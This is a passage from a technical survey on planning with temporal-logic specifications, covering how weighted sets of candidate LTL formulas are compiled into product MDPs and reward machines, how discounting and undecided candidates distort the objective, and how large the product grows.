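*Markov decision processes and regular events* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1998; conference version 1990) starts from a finite list of desirable properties of infinite runs and gives each run a reward that depends on which of them it satisfies. Expected satisfaction is the case in which this reward is the total weight of the satisfied properties. The weights had a different meaning in that paper, because the designer wanted every property on the list and none was a guess about what someone else wanted.

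Planning researchers reached a similar problem by starting from rewards. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, consider a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee, but only if someone has asked for it. They write each reward as a pair of a formula and a number, and the robot receives the number in every state where the formula is true. Their formulas describe the present and the past, such as "there is coffee now, and there was a request at some earlier step." Such a formula is either true or false at every step, so it is always clear when the robot earns the reward. Formulas about the future lack this advantage, which causes several of the difficulties below.

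Their algorithm attaches a label to each state that records the relevant history. Suppose P and Q are the only propositions, and the robot earns a reward whenever Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. If Q is false, the label only has to record whether P was true one step ago, which will matter at the next step. If Q is true, it also has to record whether P was true two steps ago. The two states where Q is false need two labels each and the two where Q is true need four each, so the original four states become 12.

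In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2006), Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues switched to forward-looking formulas with a special symbol marking when the robot should receive its reward. In their smallest example, a robot can move between a state where p is false and one where p is true, and it earns a reward only the first time p becomes true. The equivalent MDP has four states because it needs an extra bit to record whether p has been true before. Thiébaux and colleagues update the formulas by progression, so a search from the initial state can create the extended states as it reaches them. Shah, Li and Shah later built their product in a similar way.

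### The extended MDP

Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces*, give the construction in a form that carries over almost directly to weighted sets. They start with a process that has states S, actions A and transition probabilities Tr, like an MDP, but whose reward depends on the whole history. A list of pairs (φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ) defines this reward. After a history h, the robot receives

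R(h) = the sum of rᵢ over all i such that h satisfies φᵢ

The formulas are written in a logic that adds regular expressions to LTL and is interpreted over finite traces, so every finite history either satisfies or violates each formula.

For each φᵢ, there is a smallest deterministic automaton with a set of states Qᵢ, an initial state, a transition function δᵢ and a set of accepting states Fᵢ. After any history, the automaton is in an accepting state exactly when that history satisfies φᵢ. The extended MDP runs all m automata alongside the environment:

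- The states are the tuples (q₁, …, qₘ, s), with one state from each automaton and one from the environment.
- The actions are the same as before.
- The probability that action a leads from (q₁, …, qₘ, s) to (q′₁, …, q′ₘ, s′) is Tr(s, a, s′) if q′ᵢ = δᵢ(qᵢ, s) for every i, and 0 otherwise.
- The reward for taking action a in (q₁, …, qₘ, s) is the sum of rᵢ over all i such that δᵢ(qᵢ, s) is in Fᵢ.

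The s in δᵢ(qᵢ, s) is a full entry of the history, which can include the chosen action as well as the state. The old automaton states and the new entry determine the new automaton states, so all the randomness comes from the environment.

The main theorem states that this MDP is equivalent to the original process, in a sense that Bacchus and colleagues had defined. Two functions have to connect the processes. One of them, τ, maps each extended state to the environment state inside it. The other, σ, maps each environment state to the extended version in which a run would start. They must meet three conditions:

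1. τ(σ(s)) = s for every environment state s.
2. If an action can lead from s₁ to s₂, then it leads from each extended version of s₁ to exactly one extended version of s₂, with the same probability.
3. If an extended run begins in a starting version and matches an original run state by state, both earn the same reward.

For the product, τ deletes the automaton states and σ adds the initial ones, so the first condition holds. The second holds because every automaton has exactly one move for each input. The third holds because the history determines each automaton's state, and automaton i accepts exactly when the history satisfies φᵢ. Both processes therefore add up the same rᵢ.

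The original runs and the extended runs therefore correspond one to one, with equal probabilities and rewards. A robot can use a policy for the extended MDP in the real environment by updating the automata as it goes and looking up the action for the current tuple. The policy has the same value in both processes. Bacchus and colleagues had already shown that the best policy based on tuples is as good as the best policy based on complete histories. This is because any policy that uses the full history of the original process can also run in the extended MDP, and an MDP always has an optimal policy that uses only the current state.

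### From rewards to a weighted set

To get the objective from the previous section, we set rᵢ = wᵢ, so that satisfying a candidate earns its weight. We also have to change when the robot receives the reward. In the basic construction of Brafman and colleagues, it receives rᵢ after every step at which the history so far satisfies φᵢ. If F bowl has weight 0.7 and the robot places the bowl at step 3 of a ten-step run, it collects 0.7 eight times. A robot that does nothing collects the weight of G ¬fork at every step. The total then depends on how long each candidate has been true, which is unrelated to how likely that candidate is to be the right one.

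Suppose instead that the robot receives the weights of all satisfied candidates once, at the end of the run, without discounting. Let Iᵢ be 1 if the run satisfies φᵢ and 0 if it does not. The expected reward of policy π is then

E[w₁I₁ + … + wₙIₙ] = w₁P₁(π) + … + wₙPₙ(π) = V(π)

This holds however much the candidates overlap or conflict, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations.

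As long as the robot gets no new evidence about the true candidate during the run, its belief stays fixed, and it can average the reward over the candidates in advance without losing anything. It doesn't need a harder model in which the true candidate is a hidden part of the state. If a person watched and objected halfway through, the robot could revise its weights, and a plan made with fixed weights might no longer be the best one.

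### A product with five states

Shah, Li and Shah build this product for candidates in the obligation class. If q is the tuple of remaining formulas and x is the environment state, action a leads from (q, x) to (q′, x′) with probability

T(x′ | x, a) if q′ᵢ = prog(qᵢ, f(x′)) for every i, and 0 otherwise

In the construction of Brafman and colleagues, the automata read the state that the robot leaves. Here they read the state that it enters, so they never read the labels of the initial state. If a robot starts in a forbidden corner and leaves at once, the automaton for the rule against being there does not register a violation. An implementation can avoid this by progressing every candidate through f(x₀), the labels of the initial state, before the first action.

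Their worked example has the same structure as the small belief from the earlier sections, but it uses corners of a room instead of dishes. In terms of dishes, the stricter candidate, which requires the plate before the bowl, has weight 0.3, and the looser one has weight 0.7. The stricter candidate's automaton has four states and the looser one's has three, so there are 12 possible pairs of states, of which only five can occur.

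| State | Remaining for the stricter candidate | Remaining for the looser candidate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | G ¬fork ∧ F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate) | G ¬fork ∧ F bowl | 0 |
| Plate placed | G ¬fork ∧ F bowl | G ¬fork ∧ F bowl | 0 |
| Finished in order | G ¬fork | G ¬fork | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 |
| Bowl too early | false | G ¬fork | −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4 |
| Fork placed | false | false | −0.3 − 0.7 = −1 |

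From the start state, placing the plate leads to "plate placed", placing the bowl leads to "bowl too early", and placing the fork leads to "fork placed". From "plate placed", placing the bowl leads to "finished in order" and placing the fork leads to "fork placed". If nothing changes on the table, the product stays in the same state. The run ends when it reaches any of the three states with nonzero rewards. When every action succeeds, the best policy is to place the plate and then the bowl, which earns a reward of 1.

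The other seven pairs are impossible because of how the candidates are related. The pair (G ¬fork, false), for example, would mean that the robot had fulfilled the stricter candidate and violated the looser one, but any run that satisfies the stricter candidate also satisfies the looser one. The pair (false, G ¬fork ∧ F bowl) cannot occur either. Only an early bowl or a fork can violate the stricter candidate. A bowl fulfills F bowl at the same moment, and a fork violates both candidates. Shah, Li and Shah never create such pairs, because they begin with the original tuple and repeatedly add the tuples that one more step can reach. (The next section looks at how many remain in larger sets.)

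The product of the candidates' automata is a *reward machine*, a finite automaton that reads the truth values of propositions and outputs rewards. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. The product qualifies because it has finitely many states, its transitions are deterministic, and its reward depends only on the state it reaches. It contains no information about the environment, so it also works for a different robot or a less reliable gripper, as long as the propositions keep their meaning. Not every reward machine comes from a weighted set. For example, one that rewards a robot for each completed lap can give an unlimited total reward, while the total from a weighted set is at most 1.

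### Candidates that stay undecided

As the previous section showed, a robot may prefer to stall if it receives no reward until every candidate is true, false or purely safe. In some environments, the robot cannot finish.

Suppose the candidates are F a, with weight 0.6, and F b, with weight 0.4, where a and b mean visiting two different rooms. The robot's battery lasts for only one trip. After the robot visits the first room, F a has become true. F b stays unchanged even though the battery is empty, because progression depends only on the formula and the truth values. The tuple (true, F b) is not final, so the robot earns no reward. It also earns none if it visits the other room or never moves. The three options have expected satisfaction 0.6, 0.4 and 0, but the compiled problem gives them all the same value.

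The incompatible goals that Shah, Li and Shah tested have a similar problem. After the maximum-coverage policy has visited W0 and W1, the third candidate, F W2, is still undecided, so under the published rule the run has not ended and the robot has earned nothing. The robot could end the run by going to W2, but this would violate the other two candidates and give a total of −1. The reported behavior suggests that their program scored the runs differently, perhaps at a time limit.

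Brafman and colleagues describe a simple repair, which they designed for rewarding complete histories. The designer adds an action called "stop" and a proposition called "done". The only effect of "stop" is to make "done" true, and no action is possible after that. Each formula earns its reward only if "done" is true at the end of the history. (They write the new formula as done ∧ φᵢ. Read literally, this would require "done" to be true at the first step, which is clearly not what they mean.)

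With this change, the planner scores the trace up to "stop" as a complete trace. A remaining F b counts as violated because b never happened. The robot earns 0.6 if it stops after visiting the first room, 0.4 if it stops after visiting the second, and nothing if it stops immediately. These are the correct values, so the planner chooses the first room.

The repair has two conditions. First, a violated candidate must score 0, not −1, since otherwise a robot that can satisfy less than half of the total weight would again do better by never stopping. Second, the robot must stop. Without discounting, stopping now and waiting one more step have the same value, so a planner that breaks ties arbitrarily could wait forever and earn nothing. Setting a deadline or breaking ties in favor of stopping prevents this.

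Another drawback, which Brafman and colleagues point out, is that the whole reward arrives as a "surprise" at the final action. They suggest looking for ways to give part of it earlier, to guide search and learning. One way is to give the change in the score as the reward at every step. Let C(q) be the total weight of the candidates that would count as satisfied if the run ended in the tuple q. A move from q to q′ earns C(q′) − C(q). Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final score minus the initial score. The initial score is the same for all policies, so the ranking of policies does not change. In the example with the two rooms, the robot now earns 0.6 as soon as it reaches the first room, and it doesn't need a "stop" action.

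### Rules that still apply at the end

When the run ends, Shah, Li and Shah count a remaining rule such as G ¬fork as satisfied. This is exact if the robot can guarantee that it will keep the rule afterwards, for example by standing still.

The published reward is too optimistic if something other than the agent's own actions can break a rule after the run ends. For example, a drone might have to deliver a package and never enter a neighbor's airspace. If it hovers near the boundary after the delivery, the wind has a 1% chance of pushing it across at each step. The probability that it keeps the rule for another 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If it hovers there forever, it will almost certainly break the rule eventually. The published reward is the same whether the drone finishes near the boundary or in a sheltered spot, so it doesn't lead the planner to choose the sheltered spot. The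 designer can fix this by continuing the run for as long as the rule matters and scoring it only at the end. Rewarding the drone at each step by the change in its score also works, since a later violation subtracts the weight it has already earned.

The same issue can come up in the middle of a run. Suppose two candidates are G ¬fork ∧ F plate and G ¬fork ∧ F bowl. After the robot places the plate, only G ¬fork remains of the first candidate. If that candidate were alone, this would be a final state, but the run continues because the bowl is missing, and placing a fork would still violate both candidates. The transition rule of Shah, Li and Shah handles this correctly by progressing every candidate at every step. A program that saved time by freezing each candidate in its first final state would miss the violation of the first candidate.

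If every candidate in the set is safe, the first tuple is already final, so the robot would receive the full reward before doing anything. This is harmless if the robot is free to do nothing, but it makes the compiled problem useless for a robot that has to keep moving while it obeys the rules.

### Discounting

The equation for V(π) gives a reward the same value whenever it arrives. Shah, Li and Shah trained the policies in their small simulated world with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, so a reward that arrives n steps later is worth 0.95ⁿ as much.

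Suppose the bowl is within reach but the plate is in another room, and fetching it takes 18 extra steps. Placing the bowl alone earns 0.4 now. Fetching the plate first earns 1 later, which is worth 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.397 after discounting. A planner that maximizes discounted reward therefore places the bowl immediately and achieves an expected satisfaction of 0.7, although it could have reached 1.

The scale also affects how many extra steps the planner will take. If a violated candidate scores 0, placing the bowl alone earns 0.7, and fetching the plate stops being worthwhile at only seven extra steps, since 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.698. Discounting shrinks the constant difference between the two scales more in longer runs, so the scales are no longer equivalent and can rank runs differently.

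This matters little for the dinner table in the main experiment. Every complete run has to place all eight objects, which are equally hard to place, so breaking an ordering rule saves no time. The risk is greater when satisfying another candidate requires a long detour.

A larger γ makes longer detours acceptable. On the ±1 scale, a detour of 100 steps is worthwhile in the example only if γ is above 0.4^(1/100), or about 0.991. But for any fixed γ below 1, a long enough detour reverses the choice. A designer who knows the environment can choose γ accordingly, but if the robot is still learning how its actions work, the required γ may be unknown.

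The planner can also avoid discounting. Etessami and colleagues solve the undiscounted problem of reaching several sets of target states with a linear program whose variables are the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state. These numbers can be infinite if the robot wanders forever, so the method first removes all states from which the robot cannot reach any target. For a weighted set, each candidate's targets are the final states in which that candidate counts as satisfied, and the objective is the weighted sum of the probabilities of reaching them.

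### Tasks without an end

Final states are of little use for a formula outside the obligation class, such as the patrolling robot's G F kitchen. After any finite history, the robot can still satisfy or violate the formula. Progression never turns it into true, false or a purely safe formula, so the robot would never receive a reward. Adding a "stop" action would change the task, because G F kitchen is true on a finite trace whenever the last step is in the kitchen. The robot could go there once and stop.

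Such formulas need automata that accept or reject an infinite run based on which states recur forever. A Büchi automaton accepts a run that visits at least one accepting state infinitely often. A co-Büchi automaton accepts a run that visits rejecting states only finitely often. The product with the environment has the same form as before, but the planner has to satisfy these recurrence conditions instead of reaching a final state.

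*Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which is to find *end components*. These are parts of the product that the robot can stay inside forever and in which it can get from any state to any other. Once inside, the robot has a policy that visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1. If doing so meets the automaton's condition, the component is accepting. The highest probability of satisfying the formula is then the highest probability of reaching an accepting component, so these components take the place of the final states.

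With several candidates, the total weight that the robot satisfies within a component can depend on how it behaves there. Suppose G F kitchen has weight 0.6 and F G ¬kitchen, which means staying out of the kitchen from some point on, has weight 0.4. A robot that can move freely around the house can satisfy either candidate without leaving its component, but it cannot satisfy both. The component is therefore worth 0.6, the largest total weight that the robot can satisfy by staying there.

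The automata are also harder to build. Translating LTL usually first produces a nondeterministic automaton, in which one input can allow several moves, and making it deterministic is difficult. Planning in an MDP can skip that step if the nondeterministic automaton is "good for MDPs", meaning the planner can choose the automaton's moves along with its own actions and still achieve the correct maximum probability of satisfying the formula in every finite MDP.

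Another approach is to build the automata from simpler ones for finite traces. The logic LTLf+ can require a finite-trace condition to hold for some prefix of the infinite run, for every prefix, for infinitely many, or for all but finitely many. Boolean combinations of these four requirements can express everything that LTL can. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) gives the first translation from LTL into LTLf+. The automata can still be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as with the usual method, but most of the construction uses finite-trace automata, which are easy to minimize.

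Discounting causes more trouble here, because the obvious reward, one point for each visit to an accepting state, favors frequent visits over guaranteed ones. *DeepLTL* (2024) illustrates this with an example adapted from Cameron Voloshin and colleagues. Action a always leads to a cycle with an accepting state. Action b leads to such a cycle with probability 0.99 and to a dead end with probability 0.01. Suppose the cycle after a visits its accepting state every second step and the cycle after b visits its own every step. With γ = 0.95, a is worth 1/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3 and b is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.95) = 19.8, so the planner picks b even though it can reach the dead end.

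Eventual discounting, proposed by Voloshin and colleagues, applies the discount once per accepting visit instead of once per time step. Both cycles then have the same value, and a is the better choice because it never fails. *DeepLTL* extends the method to a probability distribution over formulas, but there the robot knows which formula it currently has to satisfy, whereas with a weighted set it has to act without knowing.

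Other designs keep conventional discounting and rely on factors close to 1. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) uses two discount factors, depending on the state, and both must be near 1 for the reward's optimum to match the highest satisfaction probability. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves that, under an assumption about the product, the two optima coincide for some reward bound and discount factor. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) replace discounting with the long-run average reward and prove that their translation preserves optimal policies for every LTL formula. The translated rewards need finite memory because a reward that depends only on the latest step is not enough in general.

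These methods mostly handle one formula at a time. *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) treats several infinite-run objectives together and lets the designer weight them. The method translates them into a single reward signal, and a policy that maximizes this reward also maximizes the weighted sum of the satisfaction probabilities. If the weights are the candidates' probabilities, this sum is the expected satisfaction of the weighted set, which can contain any LTL formula.

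## How large the product becomes

The compiled problem can be much larger than the environment. If the environment has |X| states and the automaton of candidate i has |Qᵢ| states, the number of combined states can be as high as

|X| × |Q₁| × … × |Qₙ|

A complicated formula can have a large automaton, each additional candidate multiplies the product's size by the size of its own automaton, and the environment multiplies it once more. The environment is the least concern of the three because it contributes only one factor, however many candidates there are.

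### The automaton of a single formula

Progression turns a formula into a Boolean combination of its own subformulas. k subformulas have 2ᵏ possible truth assignments and therefore 2^(2ᵏ) Boolean functions, each of which could be a separate state. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) gives a doubly exponential bound of this form for formulas on finite traces. The bound for infinite traces is also doubly exponential, even though the normal form that Weinhuber and colleagues use can be exponentially longer than the formula.

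Some short formulas do need this many states. Suppose that people can put n pieces on a table and take them away again, and that a bell rings once. The requirement is that the arrangement on the table at the bell has already appeared at some earlier step. In LTL, this is

F(¬bell ∧ M₁ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ), where Mᵢ = (pᵢ ∧ F(bell ∧ pᵢ)) ∨ (¬pᵢ ∧ F(bell ∧ ¬pᵢ))

The formula's length grows linearly with n, the number of pieces. But until the bell rings, the automaton has to record which of the 2ⁿ possible arrangements have appeared. There are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of arrangements, and each needs its own state, so three pieces require at least 256 states and five require more than four billion.

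Such formulas are rare in practice. Brafman and colleagues remark that most automata have a manageable size, citing experiments by Deian Tabakov and Moshe Vardi. The formulas that a robot infers from demonstrations are especially simple, because the template joins short clauses with "and" and never nests one clause inside another.

In the dinner-table experiment of Shah, Li and Shah, the automaton of the most likely candidate had 193 states, the expected number for eight "eventually" clauses and one ordering clause. The two ordered pieces have three legal stages (neither in place, the first in place, both in place), each of the other six pieces is either in place or not, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and one more state represents failure, for a total of 3 × 64 + 1 = 193. Without the ordering clause, the automaton would have 2⁸ = 256 states. A stricter formula can have a smaller automaton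 because breaking a rule leads to the same failure state whatever else is on the table. A formula that fixed the order of all eight pieces would need only ten states.

### Independent candidates

The product can grow exponentially with the number of candidates, even when every formula is tiny. Suppose the candidates are F p₁, …, F pₙ, each with a positive weight, and the goals can come true in any order. Each automaton has two states, F pᵢ and "true". The product needs one state for every set of goals that the robot may have achieved so far, which makes 2ⁿ states, or 33,554,432 for n = 25.

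No deterministic machine with fewer than 2ⁿ states can do the same job, even if it only has to output the weighted sum at the end of the trace. With fewer states, two different sets of achieved goals, A and B, would lead to the same state. One of them, say A, contains a goal pᵢ that the other lacks. If every goal except pᵢ then comes true, the score is 1 after A, because all goals have been achieved, and 1 − wᵢ after B, because pᵢ has not. The machine ends in the same state in both cases and outputs the same score, so it must be wrong in one of them.

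How many reachable states the automaton adds to the compiled problem depends on what the environment state already includes. If the goals are to visit 25 rooms and the environment state is only the robot's current room, the compiled problem has to add the set of rooms visited so far. This set always includes the current room, so there are 25 × 2²⁴ = 419,430,400 reachable combinations. If the goals are instead to put 25 dishes on a table, and each dish stays there once placed, the environment already has 2²⁵ states. The set of achieved goals is the set of dishes on the table, so the automaton adds no reachable states.

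### Whether the robot needs all this memory

A good policy can be simple even when the product is large. For example, if the robot can visit all 25 rooms without any risk, it can follow a fixed route and remember only how far along the route it is.

This shortcut doesn't work when some outcomes are random. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) describes a robot that passes through k junctions where chance sends it left or right with equal probability, then k more where it can choose. There are 2k goals, "left at junction i" and "right at junction i" for each i, and the robot can achieve each of them in either half of the run. To achieve them all, it has to choose the opposite of what chance chose at every junction, so it must remember k binary outcomes. Randour and colleagues prove that no policy with fewer than 2ᵏ memory states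 achieves every goal with probability 1, even if it randomizes. With k = 12, the environment has about 70 states and there are 24 candidates, but a policy that achieves them all with probability 1 needs at least 4,096 memory states.

The returns from added memory also diminish quickly in this example. If the 24 candidates have equal weights, a robot that remembers nothing still has an expected satisfaction of 0.75, because at each pair of junctions it always achieves one goal and has a 0.5 probability of achieving the other. Remembering the first six outcomes takes 64 memory states and raises expected satisfaction to 0.875. Gaining the remaining 0.125 takes 64 times as much memory.

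Randour and colleagues also prove that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some policy reaches several sets of target states with probability 1. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe that the hardest of them take more than polynomial time. The proof translates logical formulas in which the robot and chance take turns setting the variables, with one set of targets for each clause that must be true. If all weights in a weighted set are positive, expected satisfaction equals 1 exactly when the robot satisfies every candidate with probability 1. Maximizing expected satisfaction is therefore at least as hard as this problem, even if every candidate has the form F pᵢ.

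More complicated candidates are hard even without chance. Given the automata of k candidates, the simplest question is whether any trace satisfies all of them. For the goals F pᵢ the answer is yes, but Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that the general problem is PSPACE-complete. Searching the product takes n^O(k) time, where n is the total size of the automata. Wehar (2025), in *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness*, proves that no algorithm can bring the exponent below k by any fixed amount if a conjecture by Takumi Kasai and Shigeki Iwata is true. The conjecture concerns how fast an ordinary computer can simulate a nondeterministic machine with very little memory. Without it, Wehar proves only that the problem takes at least nearly quadratic time, so a method much faster than searching the product may still exist.

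The product grows much more slowly with the number of candidates when they are nested. Suppose the candidates are to reach a building, a floor of that building and a room on that floor. An agent that reaches the room has also reached the floor and the building, so the planner only has to record the most specific goal achieved so far. Randour and colleagues prove that planning for nested goals takes polynomial time, using one copy of the environment per goal plus one more. For 25 nested goals this means 26 copies, compared with more than 33 million for 25 independent ones.

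### The worst case for general LTL formulas

Etessami and colleagues solve problems with several LTL formulas in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the size of the formulas. The worst-case bound is the same for a single formula. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis had already shown that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete even with one formula, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in doubly exponential time.

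It may seem strange that extra candidates do not raise this bound. Suppose that candidate i has length ℓᵢ and an automaton with 2^(2^ℓᵢ) states. The product then has

2^(2^ℓ₁ + … + 2^ℓₙ)

states. The sum in the exponent is at most 2^(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ), because adding numbers that are all at least 2 never gives more than multiplying them. The product is therefore at most doubly exponential in the total length of the formulas, just as a single formula of that length would be.

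The bound is too coarse to help choose a set of candidates. It does not distinguish one long formula from 25 short ones, although their automata can differ enormously in size. It is also too pessimistic for goals of the form F pᵢ, where the time is only singly exponential in the number of goals.

### When a planner can merge states

Brafman and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, no two states in the product of several automata behave in the same way, so merging states cannot make the problem smaller. Each candidate's automaton must already be minimal, meaning that no two of its states are equivalent, and the planner must track each candidate's acceptance separately.

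Suppose that two tuples, (q₁, …, qₙ) and (t₁, …, tₙ), are equivalent, so that every continuation of the trace gives each candidate the same verdict from either tuple. Then, for each candidate i, qᵢ and tᵢ are equivalent states of its automaton. Because that automaton is minimal, qᵢ and tᵢ must be the same state, so the two tuples are identical.

The theorem means that a designer who adds a candidate only has to minimize the new automaton and attach it, without minimizing the whole product again. Minimizing also takes little computation compared with building the automata. Hopcroft's algorithm minimizes a finite-trace automaton with s states in time proportional to s log s. Duret-Lutz and colleagues note that similar methods work for the automata of obligations after a linear-time preparatory step, but not for deterministic Büchi automata in general.

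But a product that is minimal in the theorem's sense can still contain tuples that the robot can never reach, because the theorem only compares tuples with one another. In the earlier example with the plate and the bowl, both automata are minimal, yet only five of the 12 tuples can occur. Building the smallest product therefore also requires a search from the initial tuple, which Brafman and colleagues recommend.

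The proof also covers every continuation of the trace, including those that the environment rules out. For the robot with the empty battery in the previous section, F b and "false" are equivalent, but the automaton has to distinguish them. A planner that analyzes the environment and the automaton together could merge them.

The theorem's condition about separate acceptance is its most important limit for weighted sets. Brafman and colleagues need the condition because each formula has its own reward, but expected satisfaction depends only on the total weight of the satisfied formulas. Suppose the two candidates, ¬bowl U plate and ¬plate U bowl, each have weight 0.5. The tuple becomes (true, false) if the plate comes first and (false, true) if the bowl does. These are different states under the theorem, but the planner can merge them because both have a score of 0.5 that can no longer change.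 It could not merge them if the weights were 0.6 and 0.4, because the scores would differ.

Merging can make a large difference for larger sets. Once all of 25 equally weighted candidates are decided, there are up to 2²⁵ patterns of satisfied and violated candidates but only 26 possible scores. Merging works less well while candidates are still undecided, because states with the same current score can lead to different later scores. For the independent goals F pᵢ, it saves no states before the end of the run, since the proof that they need 2ⁿ states used only the weighted sum.

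### Candidates that share clauses

Inferred candidates are far from independent. Shah, Li and Shah point out that many of the formulas in a belief may be logically related, which makes most tuples impossible. We can use the template the candidates come from to work out how much this shrinks the product.

Suppose every candidate is a conjunction of clauses from one list of m clauses. A clause such as F bowl is either undecided or true, and one such as G ¬fork is either still in force or false. An ordering clause such as ¬bowl U plate can be undecided, true or false. Progressing a conjunction means progressing its clauses, so the states of the m clauses determine the state of every candidate, and therefore the tuple. A candidate is false if any of its clauses is false, and otherwise it is the conjunction of its clauses that are not yet true. Since each clause has at most three states, the robot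 can reach at most 3ᵐ tuples, however many candidates there are.

For example, four goals F p₁, …, F p₄ give 15 candidates if the conjunction of each non-empty subset is a candidate. The automaton for a candidate with j goals has 2ʲ states. The product of all 15 automata has 2³² state tuples, more than four billion, but only 2⁴ = 16 of them are reachable, one for each set of achieved goals.

The bound covers any Boolean combination of the listed clauses, because the states of the clauses also determine the state of a candidate that combines them with "or" or "not". If some clauses have larger automata, the bound is the product of all the clause automata's sizes instead of 3ᵐ. A similar count appears in *Signal Temporal Logic Motion Planning via Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026), which plans for a logic with explicit time limits. Its method builds a small, constant-size automaton for each elementary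 temporal subformula and takes the product of automata joined by "and". The number of states can therefore grow exponentially with the number of these subformulas, although the planner can discard combinations with contradictory timing.

The bound depends on the number of different clauses instead of the number of candidates, which is an improvement only if the candidates share many clauses. It can also be very loose. Eight pieces allow 8 × 7 = 56 possible ordering clauses. If the candidates used only ten of these, along with the eight "eventually" clauses, the bound would be 2⁸ × 3¹⁰, or about 15 million tuples.

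The ordering clauses give a better estimate. If a run has not violated the clause ¬bowl U plate, the clause's state depends only on whether the plate has ever been in place. The whole tuple therefore depends only on which pieces have been in place so far and which candidates the run has violated. Eight pieces give 256 possible sets, so the number of tuples is at most 256 times the number of possible violation patterns. When candidates share most of their ordering clauses, a single mistake tends to violate many candidates at once, so few patterns occur.

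### The measured size

The belief in the dinner-table experiment fits this description. Its 25 candidates were on average 85% similar to the true specification. The similarity of two formulas is the number of clauses they share divided by the number that appear in either. Shah, Li and Shah report that the product automaton had 3,025 states. Twenty-five independent goals would have needed about 11,000 times as many. If each candidate's automaton had only ten states, there would be 10²⁵ conceivable tuples. Each set of pieces occurs with about 12 violation patterns on average (3,025 divided by 256), or slightly more if some combinations lead to the same tuple.

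The automaton had 3,025 states and the environment had 256, so the full product had 3,025 × 256 = 774,400 states. The automaton was almost 12 times the size of the environment, whereas Etessami and colleagues expect the environment to be far larger than the formulas in typical applications.

The planning problem is smaller than the figure of 774,400 implies, because that figure counts every pairing of an automaton state with an arrangement of the table. Suppose that all 25 candidates require all eight pieces, as the real task does, and that pieces stay where the robot puts them. While at least one candidate has not been violated, the missing pieces can be read off the remaining formulas, so each such automaton state fits only one arrangement. The automaton state in which every candidate is false can occur with any of the 256 arrangements. At most 3,024 + 256 = 3,280 states are therefore reachable,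 which is less than half a percent of the full product and about 13 times the size of the environment.

No one seems to have published a measurement for a larger weighted set since then. In their follow-up study, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah compiled a new belief each time the robot chose a query for its teacher, for a total of 4,200 queries in their simulations. Compilation must have been fast enough to repeat that often, but the tasks had at most five places to visit and five to avoid, and the paper gives no automaton sizes. The evidence for small products therefore comes from one belief about one task, with candidates that one program inferred from a single template. Formulas that several people write independently could share far fewer clauses, and their product could be much closer to the exponential worst case.

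## Sharing structure to shrink the product

The 25 candidates in the dinner-table experiment led to a small product because they shared most of their clauses. When candidates overlap less, the planner needs other ways to keep the problem manageable. The methods below are all exact, so an optimal policy for the smaller problem is also optimal for the full one. Some reduce the number of states, while others store the same states more compactly.

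### Generating only reachable states

Shah, Li and Shah build the product automaton with a forward search that leaves out logically impossible tuples. The search tries every combination of truth values, whether or not the robot could bring it about, so it still includes tuples that are logically possible but can't occur in the environment.

Suppose that 25 rooms lie in a row along a corridor, and that each candidate requires a visit to a different one. The robot starts in the first room and moves one room at a time. A search over truth values alone finds 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 tuples, one for every set of rooms. But the robot cannot reach the tenth room without passing through the first nine, so the rooms it has visited always form an unbroken stretch from the start. A search over pairs of an environment state and a tuple therefore finds only 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 pairs, one for each combination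 of the farthest room visited and the current room.

A joint search would also explain why the dinner-table example has far fewer reachable states than the full product contains. However, the result holds only for one environment and one starting state.

Brafman and colleagues describe a compromise in which the planner generates and minimizes each candidate's automaton separately, then explores their product together with the environment, starting from the initial state. Some planning algorithms, such as LAO*, go further and create states only as needed during the search. With a good estimate of which states are promising, they often generate only a fraction of the reachable states.

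### Tracking shared clauses once

Suppose 25 candidates all contain the same eight "eventually" clauses, and each also contains some of ten ordering clauses. A program that stores a separate formula for each candidate progresses the same eight clauses 25 times at every step. It could instead progress each of the 18 different clauses once and work out every candidate's state from the results.

This saves time and memory, but it can increase the number of states. When a candidate becomes false, its formula no longer contains information about its other clauses. If all 25 candidates are false, there is only one tuple, but a program that keeps tracking the clauses still distinguishes 256 sets of pieces. The program can avoid these extra states if it stops tracking a clause once every candidate that contains it is decided.

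De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, apply the same principle to subformulas. Their logic replaces the operators that look ahead with operators that look back:

- Y φ ("yesterday") is true if φ was true one step ago. It is always false at the first step.
- φ S ψ ("since") is true if ψ is true now or was true at some earlier step, and φ has been true at every step after that one.
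- O φ ("once") is true if φ is true now or was true at some earlier step.
- H φ ("historically") is true if φ is true now and was true at every earlier step.

O and H are abbreviations defined using S. A finite trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's last step, so F bowl becomes O bowl and G ¬fork becomes H ¬fork.

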